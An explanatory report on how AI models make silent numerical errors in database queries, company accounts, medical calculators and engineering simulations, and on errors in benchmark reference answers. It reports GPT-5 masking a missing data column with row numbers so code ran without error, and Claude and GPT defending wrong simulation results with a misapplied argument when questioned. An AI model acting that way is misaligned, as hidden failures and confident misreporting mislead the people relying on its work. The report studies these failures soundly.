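A database runs a query if its grammar is valid and the tables and columns exist, even if the query totals the wrong orders. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives an example with three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30 and a pending order with no amount yet. The sum function in SQL, the standard database language, skips missing values, so a query over all orders and a query over completed orders both return $100. Once someone enters $50 for the pending order, the first query returns $150 and the second still returns $100. One of the queries was wrong from the start, but comparing their totals would not have shown this until the amount was entered.

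The Oracle study introduced earlier, *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, shows how common such failures can become once a model knows the right table and column names. Independent researchers, not Oracle itself, put 500 questions about a standard supply-chain database to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The numbers below compare its results without any column names and with the names that their software supplied:

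| Result | Without column names | With column names |
|---|---|---|
| Query failed with an error message | 488 | 13 |
| Query ran and gave the right result | 11 | 313 |
| Query ran and gave a wrong result | 1 | 174 |

The column names made the model far more useful but also raised the number of silent errors from 1 to 174, or 36% of the queries that ran. Most of the 174 were probably aggregation errors. The other wrong queries mainly joined tables incorrectly or dropped or reversed a condition.

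The model answered 96% of the simple questions correctly, 95% of the medium ones and 41% of the complex ones. The researchers' software could also flag wrong results and prompt the model to try again, but this fixed none of the 174. A stronger model would probably do better. In ordinary use, however, the software would have no reference answer, so it could not reliably flag wrong results.

Liang and colleagues examined failed queries from newer models in November 2026. They gave 155 questions to ByteDance's Doubao Lite and OpenAI's GPT Sol, and 453 of the resulting queries ran but matched none of the reference answers. They sampled 100 of these queries and used OpenAI's Codex to label the differences. The most common difference was in the columns returned, which Codex found in 46 queries. It found a different source table or join in 28 and aggregation differences in 27. Some queries had several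 labels.

Not all of these 100 queries were wrong. One returned a shop's opening year and staff size in the order the question asked for, while the reference had them reversed. In another, the model counted friends for all 16 students in a table, including two with none, whom the references left out. If the students had 28 friends in total, the average would be 1.75 across all 16 students and 2 across the other 14, and the correct figure would depend on the wording of the question.

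### Errors in the reference queries

Some published reference queries are wrong. For *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed about 2,500 training examples from BIRD, one of the most widely used benchmarks for database queries. They looked for mishandled ties, duplicates and missing values, and for totals over the wrong groups. They corrected 52% of the reference queries and 26% of the questions. An earlier review of about 500 BIRD test questions corrected 26.5% of the reference queries.

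If a reference query counts some loans twice, the test gives no credit to a model that counts them once and passes a model that makes the same mistake.

Faulty grading can make a model look worse than it is, but it can also make a model look better. When queries are graded by their results, a wrong query can pass because it returns the right rows on one particular database. Zhu and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 32.8% for this kind of grading. Liang and colleagues tested the same problem with 1,206 questions that each had two possible readings and a reference query for each. In 424 cases, the two queries returned the same answer until the researchers swapped two values in a column.

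The best results with corrected references are much higher than those in the Oracle study. Zhu and colleagues trained the open model Kimi K2.6 on their corrected examples, and it scored 94.2% on a fully corrected BIRD test set, getting about one query in 17 wrong. Human experts had scored 93.0% on a different set of BIRD questions.

### Units, periods and signs in company accounts

There are many ways to pick a believable but wrong number from company accounts. For example, Chinese interim reports are cumulative, so the half-year report covers January to June and does not state the second quarter separately. Amounts may also be in units of 10,000 yuan, which are common in China and easy to mistake for thousands.

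Suppose a company had sales of 250 million yuan in the first quarter and 600 million in the first half. In the previous year, its sales were 480 million in the first half and 1,000 million for the full year. Its operating costs are 100 million and its financial expenses are −10 million, because it received more interest than it paid.

| Question | Correct answer | Mistake | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
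| Sales in the second quarter | 600 − 250 = 350 million | Using the half-year figure | 600 million |
| Sales in the 12 months to June | 600 + 1,000 − 480 = 1,120 million | Doubling the half-year figure | 1,200 million |
| Half-year sales in units of 10,000 yuan | 60,000 | Converting to thousands | 600,000 |
| Operating costs plus financial expenses | 100 − 10 = 90 million | Dropping the minus sign | 110 million |

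A lost minus sign shifts the total by twice the amount, as the accountant's slip at Fidelity did.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, tested models on such questions in July with FinIndices, a benchmark built from the accounts of 829 listed companies. Its 640 test questions require models to choose the right periods, convert units and combine figures from several statements. Some also include reports for periods that the question doesn't need. The models had to calculate either one number or a table of about eight:

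| Model | One number, formula supplied | One number, no formula | Table, formulas supplied | Table, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

Giving these models the formula greatly improved their accuracy, which suggests that many failures came from choosing the wrong calculation. Even then, they got more than a fifth of the single numbers wrong. The scores combine errors of unit, period, sign and accounting knowledge, so they do not give a separate rate for each type.

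Tong and colleagues conclude that producing a table weakens a model's reasoning. However, the lower score for tables is not good evidence that the individual values were less accurate, because a table earned credit only if every value in it was right. If Gemini had an independent 79.6% chance of getting each of eight values right, it would complete only 16% of the tables correctly, far below its actual 70.7%.

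In US filings, too, models have trouble with questions that span several years. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026), presented in August, tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about 43 companies. Accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions that followed one company over several years than on questions about a single passage, and one of the typical errors was using information from the wrong period. Many of the questions required a written explanation, so the 18.6% figure reflects more than numerical errors.

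### What calculating in code can fix

A model that answers directly can make arithmetic mistakes, and using code removes most of that risk. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations in March without letting them run code. Each model received a private-equity spreadsheet as plain text and answered questions about the companies in each fund. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 82.4% of its answers correct.

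Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. Three of the best models together answered 93.6% of simple lookups correctly, 76.2% of questions that mostly asked for totals, averages or maximums, and 33.3% of those that asked for the median of a debt ratio. The grading allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, so some answers counted as correct were slightly wrong.

Ravnik and colleagues recommend using a model only to read the values from the spreadsheet and an ordinary program to do the calculations. A program sorts, divides and finds medians exactly, so this should remove many of the errors on the harder questions.

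It would not remove errors in the choice of values. The same three models were right only 66.7% of the time when they counted the companies in each fund, which requires finding where one fund ends and the next begins. Suppose a fund has three companies worth 40, 50 and 60 million, and the next fund starts with a company worth 200 million. The average for the first fund is 50 million. If the model includes the fourth company by mistake, the program correctly averages the four values it was given and returns 87.5 million.

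MBABench-2.0 gives stronger evidence for this limit because its agents built spreadsheets in which software did the arithmetic. Most of their inaccurate attempts still came from misread instructions or poor judgement. If code counts the full monthly salary twice a month, the total is wrong even though the addition is correct.

### When the data are missing

Sometimes the correct response is to say that the answer cannot be calculated. Tong and colleagues left a necessary report out of some questions and, for those questions, accepted only a statement that the information was insufficient.

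Jamie Twiss, who runs the lending analytics company Carrington Labs, described a small test of this kind in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. A short Python program tried to add 1 to a column called "index_value", which did not exist, and stopped with an error. Twiss gave the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, mainly variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary.

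GPT-4 usually exposed the problem, for example by adding code that reported the missing column. GPT-5 used the row number in place of the missing column every time, so the program ran without an error and filled the new column with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which were unrelated to the missing data. Twiss saw similar behaviour in some newer Claude models.

In a lending model, such a column could pass for real data until someone asked where it came from. But the test used a single toy problem with ten attempts per model, and its design made the bad repair more likely. The prompt asked only for code, which discouraged an explanation, and "index_value" sounds like a row number, unlike "loan_balance". The models are also out of date. The test shows how a repair can turn a visible failure into a silent one, but measuring how often this happens would require many more tasks and current models.

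### Why the scores may not hold for a firm's own files

Benchmark tasks are clearer than most requests at work. *SpreadsheetBench 2* started with about 400 candidate tasks. Reviewers dropped about 80 and repaired 96 of the rest, so that each had complete instructions and one correct answer. When an analyst asks an agent to "update the revenue sheet", nobody has reviewed the request in this way, and the agent may have to guess whether revenue includes refunds. Everyone in the department may know the answer without having written it down.

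The test data also differ from the data firms use. Firms rarely publish their internal spreadsheets, so Ravnik and colleagues copied the layouts of eight real files and filled them with invented values. Those values could break relationships that hold in real accounts, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. An agent that checked its work against those relationships would get less help from the test files than from a firm's own. The Oracle researchers designed their software with the test database in mind, so it might choose the wrong tables more often on other databases.

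A firm's error rate could also be lower than a benchmark's. About half of the tasks in MBABench-2.0 are in its two hardest grades, and the best agents solved most of the easy ones. A firm that mainly needs simple monthly totals might see few errors.

The firm can measure the agent's error rate by giving it past jobs with independently confirmed results. If the agent gets 50 out of 50 typical jobs right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would have to get about 300 right in a row.

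## Controlled tests in medicine

A finance firm can test an agent on past jobs whose results it already knows. Medicine has a public collection of similar tasks, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a figure such as kidney function or stroke risk, which is then compared with a reference value. Researchers have used the collection to find which part of a calculation models get wrong. Several also found that many of the reference values were wrong.

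### Five steps from a patient's notes to a number

A medical calculation has five steps: choosing the formula, finding the values in the notes, converting units, doing the arithmetic and rounding. Any of them can go wrong without an error message.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, describes a 51-year-old man who weighed 49 kg. His creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 mg/dL when he came to the emergency department six days later. The calculation called for the later value, which gives a clearance of 30.3 mL/min by the Cockcroft–Gault equation. The model GLM-4.7 used the earlier one. The table adds an invented mistake at each of the other steps:

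| Step | Mistake | Clearance (correct: 30.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the formula | Using the version for women, which multiplies by 0.85 | 25.7 |
| Find the values | Taking creatinine from the earlier visit | 60.6 |
| Convert units | Entering the weight in pounds, 108 | 66.8 |
| Do the arithmetic | Leaving out the brackets around 140 − age | 122.6 |
| Round | Rounding 49/144 to 0.3 before multiplying by 89 | 26.7 |

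A program would accept all five results. Three of them are above 60, so they would raise this man's maximum dose of gabapentin from 1,400 to 3,600 mg a day.

Most tests of these steps use MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that Khandekar and colleagues released in 2024. It covers 55 calculators that clinicians use. Some are equations, like Cockcroft–Gault, and others add up points for symptoms and test results. Each case has a patient note and a question. A decimal answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value, while a point score or a date must match exactly.

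The reference values came partly from AI. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the input values, and Python scripts did the calculations. The original test set has 1,047 cases. A corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, has 1,100, or 20 for each calculator.

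### Scoring every step

A model can reach an acceptable answer using a wrong method, as the guardrail script did. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore used another AI model to judge the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. When an answer counted as correct only if all four were right, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. But the paper also replaced the 5% margin with a much stricter one, so some of the 19-point drop comes from answers that were merely imprecise.

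One of their cases involves a patient with very high blood sugar, which lowers the measured level of sodium. Doctors correct for this, and the question asked for a formula from 1999:

corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

With a sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527, the corrected sodium is 137.2. The model got 135.4 because it multiplied by 0.016, a factor from an older formula, and did not subtract 100 from the glucose. The second mistake partly cancelled the first, and the original benchmark accepted the answer because it lay between 130.4 and 144.1. That margin is 5% of the whole corrected value, most of which is the sodium level given in the question. A model that added only a third of the necessary correction would also have passed.

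Wang and colleagues also counted types of error in the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They tried giving it the formula, having it write code for the arithmetic, and doing both:

| Method | Formula errors | Arithmetic errors | Unit conversion errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 757 | 426 | 204 |
| With code | 776 | 91 | 181 |
| With the formula | 211 | 318 | 107 |
| With both | 170 | 74 | 83 |

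Of the 2,460 errors the judge found in the text answers, 204 (about 8%) were unit errors. Using code removed most of the arithmetic errors but only 11% of the unit errors. Supplying the formula reduced unit errors more, probably because a full formula includes the unit of each input.

These counts are approximate. Wang and colleagues compared the AI judge's labels with those of medical experts and found average agreement of 73% to 90%, depending on the type of error. They did not report agreement for unit errors.

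### What running the code fixes

Many tests of medical AI cover only prose answers, which are a poor guide to code. *Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses* gives a 2024 example involving the antibiotic vancomycin. The patient was a 61-year-old man who weighed 150 lb and had a creatinine of 2.3. ChatGPT wrote out the Cockcroft–Gault equation and gave a clearance of 36.3 mL/min, but a pocket calculator gives 32.6 for the same numbers.

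Running the equation as code would have prevented this error, but it would not have tested ChatGPT's assumption that the creatinine was in mg/dL. That assumption was safe here because 2.3 µmol/L would be impossibly low. Guessing the unit for a weight of 150 would have been much riskier.

*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much code helps when nothing else changes. A model wrote a short Python program for each of the 1,100 verified cases, and the program ran in a restricted environment with no built-in medical formulas. For comparison, the same model did the arithmetic in text. Both times, the model had the formula, the correct input values and the whole patient note, so it did not have to choose a formula or search for values.

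They tested two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters:

| Outcome | 7B, in text | 7B, with code | 32B, in text | 32B, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.0% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 90.5% |
| Wrong | 28.0% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| No valid answer | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 0.7% |

The smaller model's gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The larger model's gain is more reliable, although it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14.6 percentage points.

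Code also turned some wrong answers into visible failures, because a faulty program may crash. This happened less often with the larger, better model. With code, 73% of the smaller model's failures and 93% of the larger model's were wrong answers with no visible sign of error.

One reviewer classified 60 wrong answers from each model. Wrong variables or units accounted for 46 of the smaller model's errors and 32 of the larger model's. Because the models had received correct values, Ocampo Osorio and colleagues describe many of these errors as invented unit conversions. If a program received a weight of 70 kg and unnecessarily divided it by 2.2, the clearance for the 70-year-old man in the earlier kidney example would fall from 56.7 to about 26 mL/min.

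Most of the other errors, 9 of the smaller model's and 24 of the larger model's, came from taking the wrong branch of a rule. Typically, the program was one band off in a scoring table. APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, gives 3 points if one measure of oxygen transfer is between 350 and 499 and 4 points if it is 500 or more. A program that gives 4 points for a value of 400 makes the total only one point too high, which nobody would notice from the total alone.

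Without the formula and the correct values, the larger model's programs were right in only 44.7% of cases and wrong in 52.6%. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues removed both together, so they cannot say which mattered more. Krohn-Grimberghe varied only whether the prompt included the formula. Including it raised the accuracy of the model GLM-4.6V from 51.9% to 81.5%. Recalling the right formula therefore appears to be a large part of the difficulty, and a hospital can remove that part by supplying the formula.

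Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested a library of 22 hand-written calculators. When given correct values, it was right in all 440 cases it covered. When the larger model had to extract the values from the notes, the library gave a wrong answer in 0.5% of those cases and no answer in 2%. The researchers recommend using verified calculators where they exist, using generated programs elsewhere, and giving no answer where neither is trustworthy.

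### Building each calculator once

A model can also write one program for each calculator and reuse it for every patient. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in October. GPT-5.5 looked up each formula online, wrote a Python program for it and tested the program on eight past cases with known answers. If any case failed, GPT-5.5 could revise the program up to four times. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then extracted the values from each patient's notes, and the program did the calculation.

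The system answered 86.7% of the 1,100 verified cases correctly. Qwen3-8B alone, with similar training but no programs, managed 69.5%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the programs separately by giving them the correct input values. The programs GPT-5.5 wrote without looking anything up or testing them produced no error messages but were right in only 74.5% of cases. Checking whether the code ran would have caught none of the approximately 281 wrong results. With the online search and the eight test cases, accuracy rose to 94.9%, leaving about 56 wrong results, again with no error messages. Some of these may be harmless mismatches, such as a date in the wrong format.

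The paper attributes 80 of the complete system's 146 wrong answers to extraction and 66 to the programs. This split is only approximate, because the separate test implies 56 program errors and the paper does not explain the difference.

In a typical extraction error, the model counted two risk factors instead of three for a man with chest pain. He had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The notes did not list high cholesterol as a diagnosis, and the model failed to infer it from the drug. The program added the points correctly, but the missed risk factor made his heart risk score 4 instead of 5.

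An error in one of the programs was easier to overlook. A patient was taking 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, a steroid, and the question asked for the equivalent dose of another steroid, dexamethasone. To identify the drug, the program searched its name for "cortisone" before it searched for "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated the drug as cortisone, which is weaker:

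162.935 × 0.75 / 25 = 4.89 mg

The reference answer was 6.029 mg, so the program's dose was about 19% too low. A reviewer might check the conversion table, find every entry correct, and miss that the searches run in the wrong order. Eight randomly chosen test cases might not include one that exposes the error.

The reference answer also seems slightly off. By the usual conversion, 20 mg of hydrocortisone equals 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, so the dose should be 162.935 × 0.0375, or 6.11 mg. Rounding 0.0375 down to 0.037 gives 6.029 mg. Krohn-Grimberghe lists rounding partway through the calculation as a fault in this calculator. The difference is harmless in this case because it falls within the 5% margin.

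A mistake in one of these programs affects every patient with the relevant input, just as a mistake in a spreadsheet formula spreads when the formula is copied. However, a hospital has only 55 programs to inspect, instead of a new one for every patient.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LABFACTORY*, report a higher score for a similar design. Claude Opus 5 spent about 12 hours building a system with 55 calculators and checks for inconsistent units and implausible sizes in the extracted values. An AI judge accepted 94.5% of the system's answers on 1,100 notes, but only 87.6% matched the reference exactly. The true accuracy depends on how many of the 76 or so disputed answers differed from the reference only in wording or format. Wu and colleagues also published only systems that beat a preset target, so the result shows what an agent can build, but another attempt might do worse.

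### Errors in the reference calculators

All of these scores depend on the reference values. In March 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe published an audit of the benchmark's 55 calculators, after comparing each with its original publication, a clinical guideline or the website MDCalc and writing tests for it. He reports more than 20 errors, although the four categories he lists add up to exactly 20: nine in formulas or logic, five in the running of the programs, three at thresholds and three in rounding. The table gives five examples:

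| Calculator | Fault in the reference code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Morphine equivalents | Factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches instead of 2.4 | The patch counts for about one-eighteenth of its true strength |
| HOMA-IR (insulin resistance) | Multiplies in a unit conversion instead of dividing | The result is wrong by the square of the conversion factor |
| Child–Pugh (liver disease) | Molecular weight of bilirubin entered as 548.66 instead of 584.66 | Converted values are about 6% off |
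| Charlson index (other illnesses) | "Liver disease" misspelt in the code | Patients get no points for liver disease |
| CURB-65 (pneumonia) | Gives a point for blood urea nitrogen above 19 instead of above 20 | A patient with a value of 20 gets an extra point |

The spelling mistake caused a silent failure. The program looked for an entry called "liver_diease", found none and continued as if the patient had no liver disease. Converting units in the wrong direction can cause a much larger error. Converting insulin from pmol/L to the unit in the usual HOMA-IR formula requires dividing by about 6, so 60 becomes 10. Multiplying by 6 instead gives 360, which is 36 times too high.

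A few entries in the audit are updates more than corrections, such as one that replaces a liver score with a newer version. Krohn-Grimberghe also worked alone and relied heavily on AI models to review the code, but anyone can check the clearest faults, such as the misspelt entry, by reading the code.

The fentanyl error could easily affect a treatment decision. The calculator converts each opioid that a patient takes into an equivalent daily dose of morphine and adds up the results. Suppose a patient wears a patch that releases 25 micrograms of fentanyl an hour and also takes 20 mg of oxycodone a day, which has a factor of 1.5:

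| Opioid | Correct calculation | With the faulty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl patch | 25 × 2.4 = 60 mg | 25 × 0.13 = 3.25 mg |
| Oxycodone | 20 × 1.5 = 30 mg | 20 × 1.5 = 30 mg |
| Total | 90 mg | 33.25 mg |

The CDC, the US public health agency, advises particular care before raising the total to 50 mg a day or more. This patient's true total is far above that level, but the faulty total of 33.25 mg is well below it, so a doctor who relied on it might prescribe more. A pain specialist would be suspicious of the 3.25 mg figure but would not see it in the total. The factor of 0.13 is the usual one for fentanyl tablets that dissolve in the mouth, so someone probably copied it from the wrong line of a conversion table.

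In the benchmark, a model that correctly calculates 90 mg would fail, as with the faulty reference queries in the finance tests. Krohn-Grimberghe does not report how many test cases involve a fentanyl patch, so the effect of this error on published scores is unknown.

Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate every answer in the original test set without seeing the reference values, and accepted a new answer when at least four copies got roughly the same result. They concluded that at least 27% of the original values were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, a different protein. In another, the question required a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

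Copies of one model can share an error, so three doctors worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases. They agreed with the new values in 37 cases and with the original values in 10. These proportions apply only to the disputed cases, and only one doctor reviewed each case and could have made a mistake.

Ye and colleagues then graded four leading models from early 2026 against both the original and the new reference values. The models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original values and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Errors in the original values may therefore account for more than half of the answers marked wrong against them.

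Faulty values do more harm if developers also train models on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original values and the other for matching the new ones. On the 50 cases that the doctors had answered, the model scored 28% before training, 38.4% after training on the original values, and 51.9% after training on the new ones.

The corrected benchmark still had some problems. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the 198 verified cases that a weaker model had failed, and it solved 140. He attributed 29 of the other 58 failures to the model and 19 to the reference values or the grading, and could not decide on 10. When scores are above 90%, a difference of a few percentage points may therefore reflect errors in the benchmark as much as the model's ability.

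### Code for drug models and statistics

MedCalc-Bench covers only a small part of the software that affects doses. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues classify just six of its 55 calculators as mainly for dosing. Drug developers and hospital pharmacists also use pharmacokinetic models, which describe how a drug's concentration in the body changes over time. If such a model overestimates clearance by 20%, a dose based on that estimate will also be 20% too high.

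*PKGPT* describes an agent based on Gemini 3.0 Flash that writes these models for NONMEM, a standard program in the field. Without the agent's specialised instructions and repeated runs, language models typically wrote NONMEM code that failed to run. The agent produced working models for all three public datasets in the test. For theophylline, an asthma drug, the agent estimated clearance at 0.0399 litres per hour per kilogram, about 1% below a human expert's estimate of 0.0404.

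For warfarin, which prevents blood clots, the agent and the expert chose the same basic structure, but the expert's model fitted the data much better, scoring 294 on NONMEM's measure of misfit (lower is better) compared with 484 for the agent's. The difference came from adjusting the model for patients' characteristics. The agent's model had run successfully, so a user without the expert's model to compare it with might not have known that a better one was possible.

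*Assessing the Potential of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models to Assist Experts*, an older study, used ChatGPT and Copilot to write a model of an antibody given intravenously. It calls the resulting estimates highly accurate. One clearance value was 6.89 ± 0.2, but the other, for the drug's movement between parts of the body, was 45.5 ± 17.4, which is too uncertain to rely on by itself.

Studies of statistical code mostly describe failures that a user would see. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, the four models that completed any task finished 14 of 16 attempts in R but 7 of 16 in Python. The failures included variables missing from the data and calls to nonexistent packages. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), people rated AI-generated code in SAS, a language common in drug trials,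 though the tasks were general statistics. Wrong dataset and variable names often stopped the code. The raters also found incorrect model options, which can leave a program running but computing the answer to a different question.

There is very little evidence about AI-generated dose software in clinical use. The 2025 review *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models* found only a handful of studies of language models in pharmacokinetic and related work, and those mostly examined whether the code was valid and completed the task. The tests described above used prepared notes or research datasets. None measured how often AI-generated code produced wrong doses in a hospital, so they cannot provide an error rate for patients.

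## Tests and a case study in engineering

Unlike a dose calculator, which puts a few values into one formula, an engineering simulation solves for thousands of values at once, such as the temperature at every point in a furnace, and nobody can recompute them all by hand. Engineers usually first check whether the program has converged, meaning its solution satisfies the equations in the code almost exactly, but a program can converge even when those equations are wrong.

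### What a simulation has to get right

Most of these programs solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or velocity vary in space and time. Few of these equations have a formula for their solution, so the program divides the object into a mesh of small cells and relates the value in each cell to the values in its neighbours. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all these relations at once.

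The code has to specify the equations, the properties of the materials, and the boundary conditions, meaning what happens at the edges. Suppose a brick wall is 0.2 m thick and conducts 0.8 watts per metre per degree. Its inner surface is at 20 °C and its outer surface at 0 °C, so each square metre loses 0.8 × 20 / 0.2 = 80 watts. Two small faults change the results as follows:

| Fault in the code | Temperature in the middle of the wall | Heat loss per m² |
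|---|---|---|
| None | 10 °C | 80 W |
| Conductivity entered as 0.08 | 10 °C | 8 W |
| Outer surface insulated instead of at 0 °C | 20 °C | 0 W |

All three versions converge. With the wrong conductivity, even the temperatures are correct, so a temperature map would look right although the calculated heat loss was a tenth of the true value.

A poor numerical method can also cause large errors, even when the equation is correct. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoPDE*, simulated a notched disc that travels once around a circle and should end up looking as it did at the start. A simple method on a 96 × 96 grid smeared the disc so badly that the errors added up to 1.19 times the disc itself. The same method on a 256 × 256 grid took about 18 times as long and only reduced this to 0.95. A better method on the 96 × 96 grid reduced it to 0.46.

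### A newcomer builds a graphene reactor

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher used two AI assistants to simulate the production of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the real process, methane, hydrogen and argon flow at low pressure through a tube furnace at 1,273 K (1,000 °C). The methane breaks down on copper foil and leaves carbon behind.

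The researcher had studied electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had never taken a course in fluid flow or heat transfer. The assistants were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, later replaced by GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote input files for MOOSE, an open-source simulation program, in April and May 2026.

When the researcher asked for the whole model in one prompt, no simulation converged, so the failure was at least obvious. The researcher then built the model in six stages, each with a test set in advance:

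| Stage | What it adds | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Spread of methane | No methane disappears without a reaction |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed |
| 4 | Effect of heat on the flow | Gas speeds up in proportion as its density falls |
| 5 | Methane in the expanding gas | Mass balances within 1%, and no methane disappears without a reaction |
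| 6 | Reaction on the copper | Graphene covers between 0% and 100% of the foil, and methane balances within 0.3% |

Each assistant went through the stages twice, once with only the reactor's details and once with four additional rules from the scientific literature. GPT needed 36 prompts without the rules and 9 with them, and Claude needed 16 and 10, for a total of 71. Nearly all the reduction came in stage 6. The same person ran all four attempts and presumably learned along the way, so the rules may not account for all of it.

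### A wrong equation that looked like chemistry

Without the literature rules, both assistants made the same mistake in the equation that carries methane along the tube. The amount of methane passing any point each second depends on three things:

flow of methane = gas density × gas speed × methane's share of the gas

As the gas warms from 300 K to 1,273 K, it expands, so its density falls to about a quarter and its speed rises about fourfold. These changes cancel, and methane's share of the gas stays the same until something consumes it. The assistants left out the density. In a simplified tube where methane only moves with the gas, this omission would make methane's share fall to a quarter as the speed rose fourfold, as if a reaction had consumed the rest.

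Methane also spreads by diffusion in the actual model, so the false loss looked different there. In one version, methane's share of the gas dipped from 0.2500% to 0.2483% around the copper, where a real reaction would consume it. In another, the flow term was effectively removed to eliminate the dip, and the share fell to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the tube. A newcomer could easily have mistaken either pattern for a sign of graphene growth.

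The mistake came from a ready-made MOOSE component for fluids of constant density. It has no input for density, so it rejected the assistants' attempts to supply one. Claude's workaround then produced a 4.4% mass error, and the problem went away only when the model used components for gases that expand.

Switching off the reaction exposes this fault, because methane's share should then be the same everywhere. Chiang and He recommend treating any variation above 0.01% as proof of the wrong equation, whatever explanation the assistant offers. The dip near the copper was almost 70 times that limit. Stage 5 included such a test, but the fault still reached stage 6, so the researcher presumably did not apply the test strictly enough.

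### Three defences of a wrong result

The second major failure occurred in Claude's attempt with the literature rules. The model tracked coverage, the share of the copper that graphene has covered. New carbon can settle only on bare copper, so the deposition rate should include the factor (1 − coverage) and fall as the surface fills.

Claude's first version left out this factor and the hydrogen reaction that removes graphene. The second had several other faults, including a fixed methane concentration where the code should have read the local value. It also gave carbon's molar mass as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012, which is 1,000 times too large. The third had an inverted formula for gas density, and coverage reached 98.5% within half a second.

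Claude defended all three versions by citing the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the gas supplies its ingredients. When this number is low, fresh methane arrives much faster than the surface uses it, so the methane level hardly changes. That is true of this kind of reactor, but it doesn't show how long the copper should take to fill. When the researcher questioned the half-second result, Claude gave a more detailed version of the argument, then restated the conclusion.

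A rough calculation would have been more useful. A full layer corresponds to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles per square metre. In the corrected model, bare copper takes up about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ kg of methane per square metre each second, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles. At that rate, the layer would take about 91 seconds to fill, around 180 times longer than Claude's result of half a second. Chiang and He put the difference at roughly 200. The deposition rate in the GPT models gives almost 15 minutes, so the exact factor is uncertain, but Claude's result is far too short in either case.

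GPT used the same argument to defend the opposite error. In both of its attempts, mistakes in the density calculation had nearly stopped the reaction, and GPT attributed the unchanged methane level to a low Damköhler number. Since the argument can be used to explain both a reaction that is far too fast and one that has nearly stopped, it is not evidence that the model is correct.

The stage 6 tests could not catch the fast reaction either. Coverage stayed below 100% and the methane balanced almost perfectly, because every molecule can be accounted for even when the carbon deposition rate is wrong. The researcher found the faults by comparing the equations and inputs term by term with outside sources. The paper is inconsistent about the inverted density formula, which sped up the reaction according to the main text but almost stopped it according to the appendix.

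### The inlet speed

The longest-lasting error was in the speed of the gas entering the tube, which GPT set to 14.6 m/s in stage 3 of its attempt without the literature rules. The correct value can be calculated from the gas's flow rate, pressure and temperature and the tube's width.

The flow was 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute. A standard cubic centimetre is the amount of gas that fills 1 cm³ at 0 °C (273.15 K) and atmospheric pressure (101,325 Pa). The reactor's pressure was only 106.6 Pa, so the same gas took up far more space:

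1. Flow under standard conditions: 100.5 cm³/min = 1.675 × 10⁻⁶ m³/s
2. Flow at 106.6 Pa and 300 K: 1.675 × 10⁻⁶ × (101,325 / 106.6) × (300 / 273.15) = 1.749 × 10⁻³ m³/s
3. Area of a tube 2.54 cm wide: π × 0.0127² = 5.067 × 10⁻⁴ m²
4. Speed: 1.749 × 10⁻³ / 5.067 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.45 m/s

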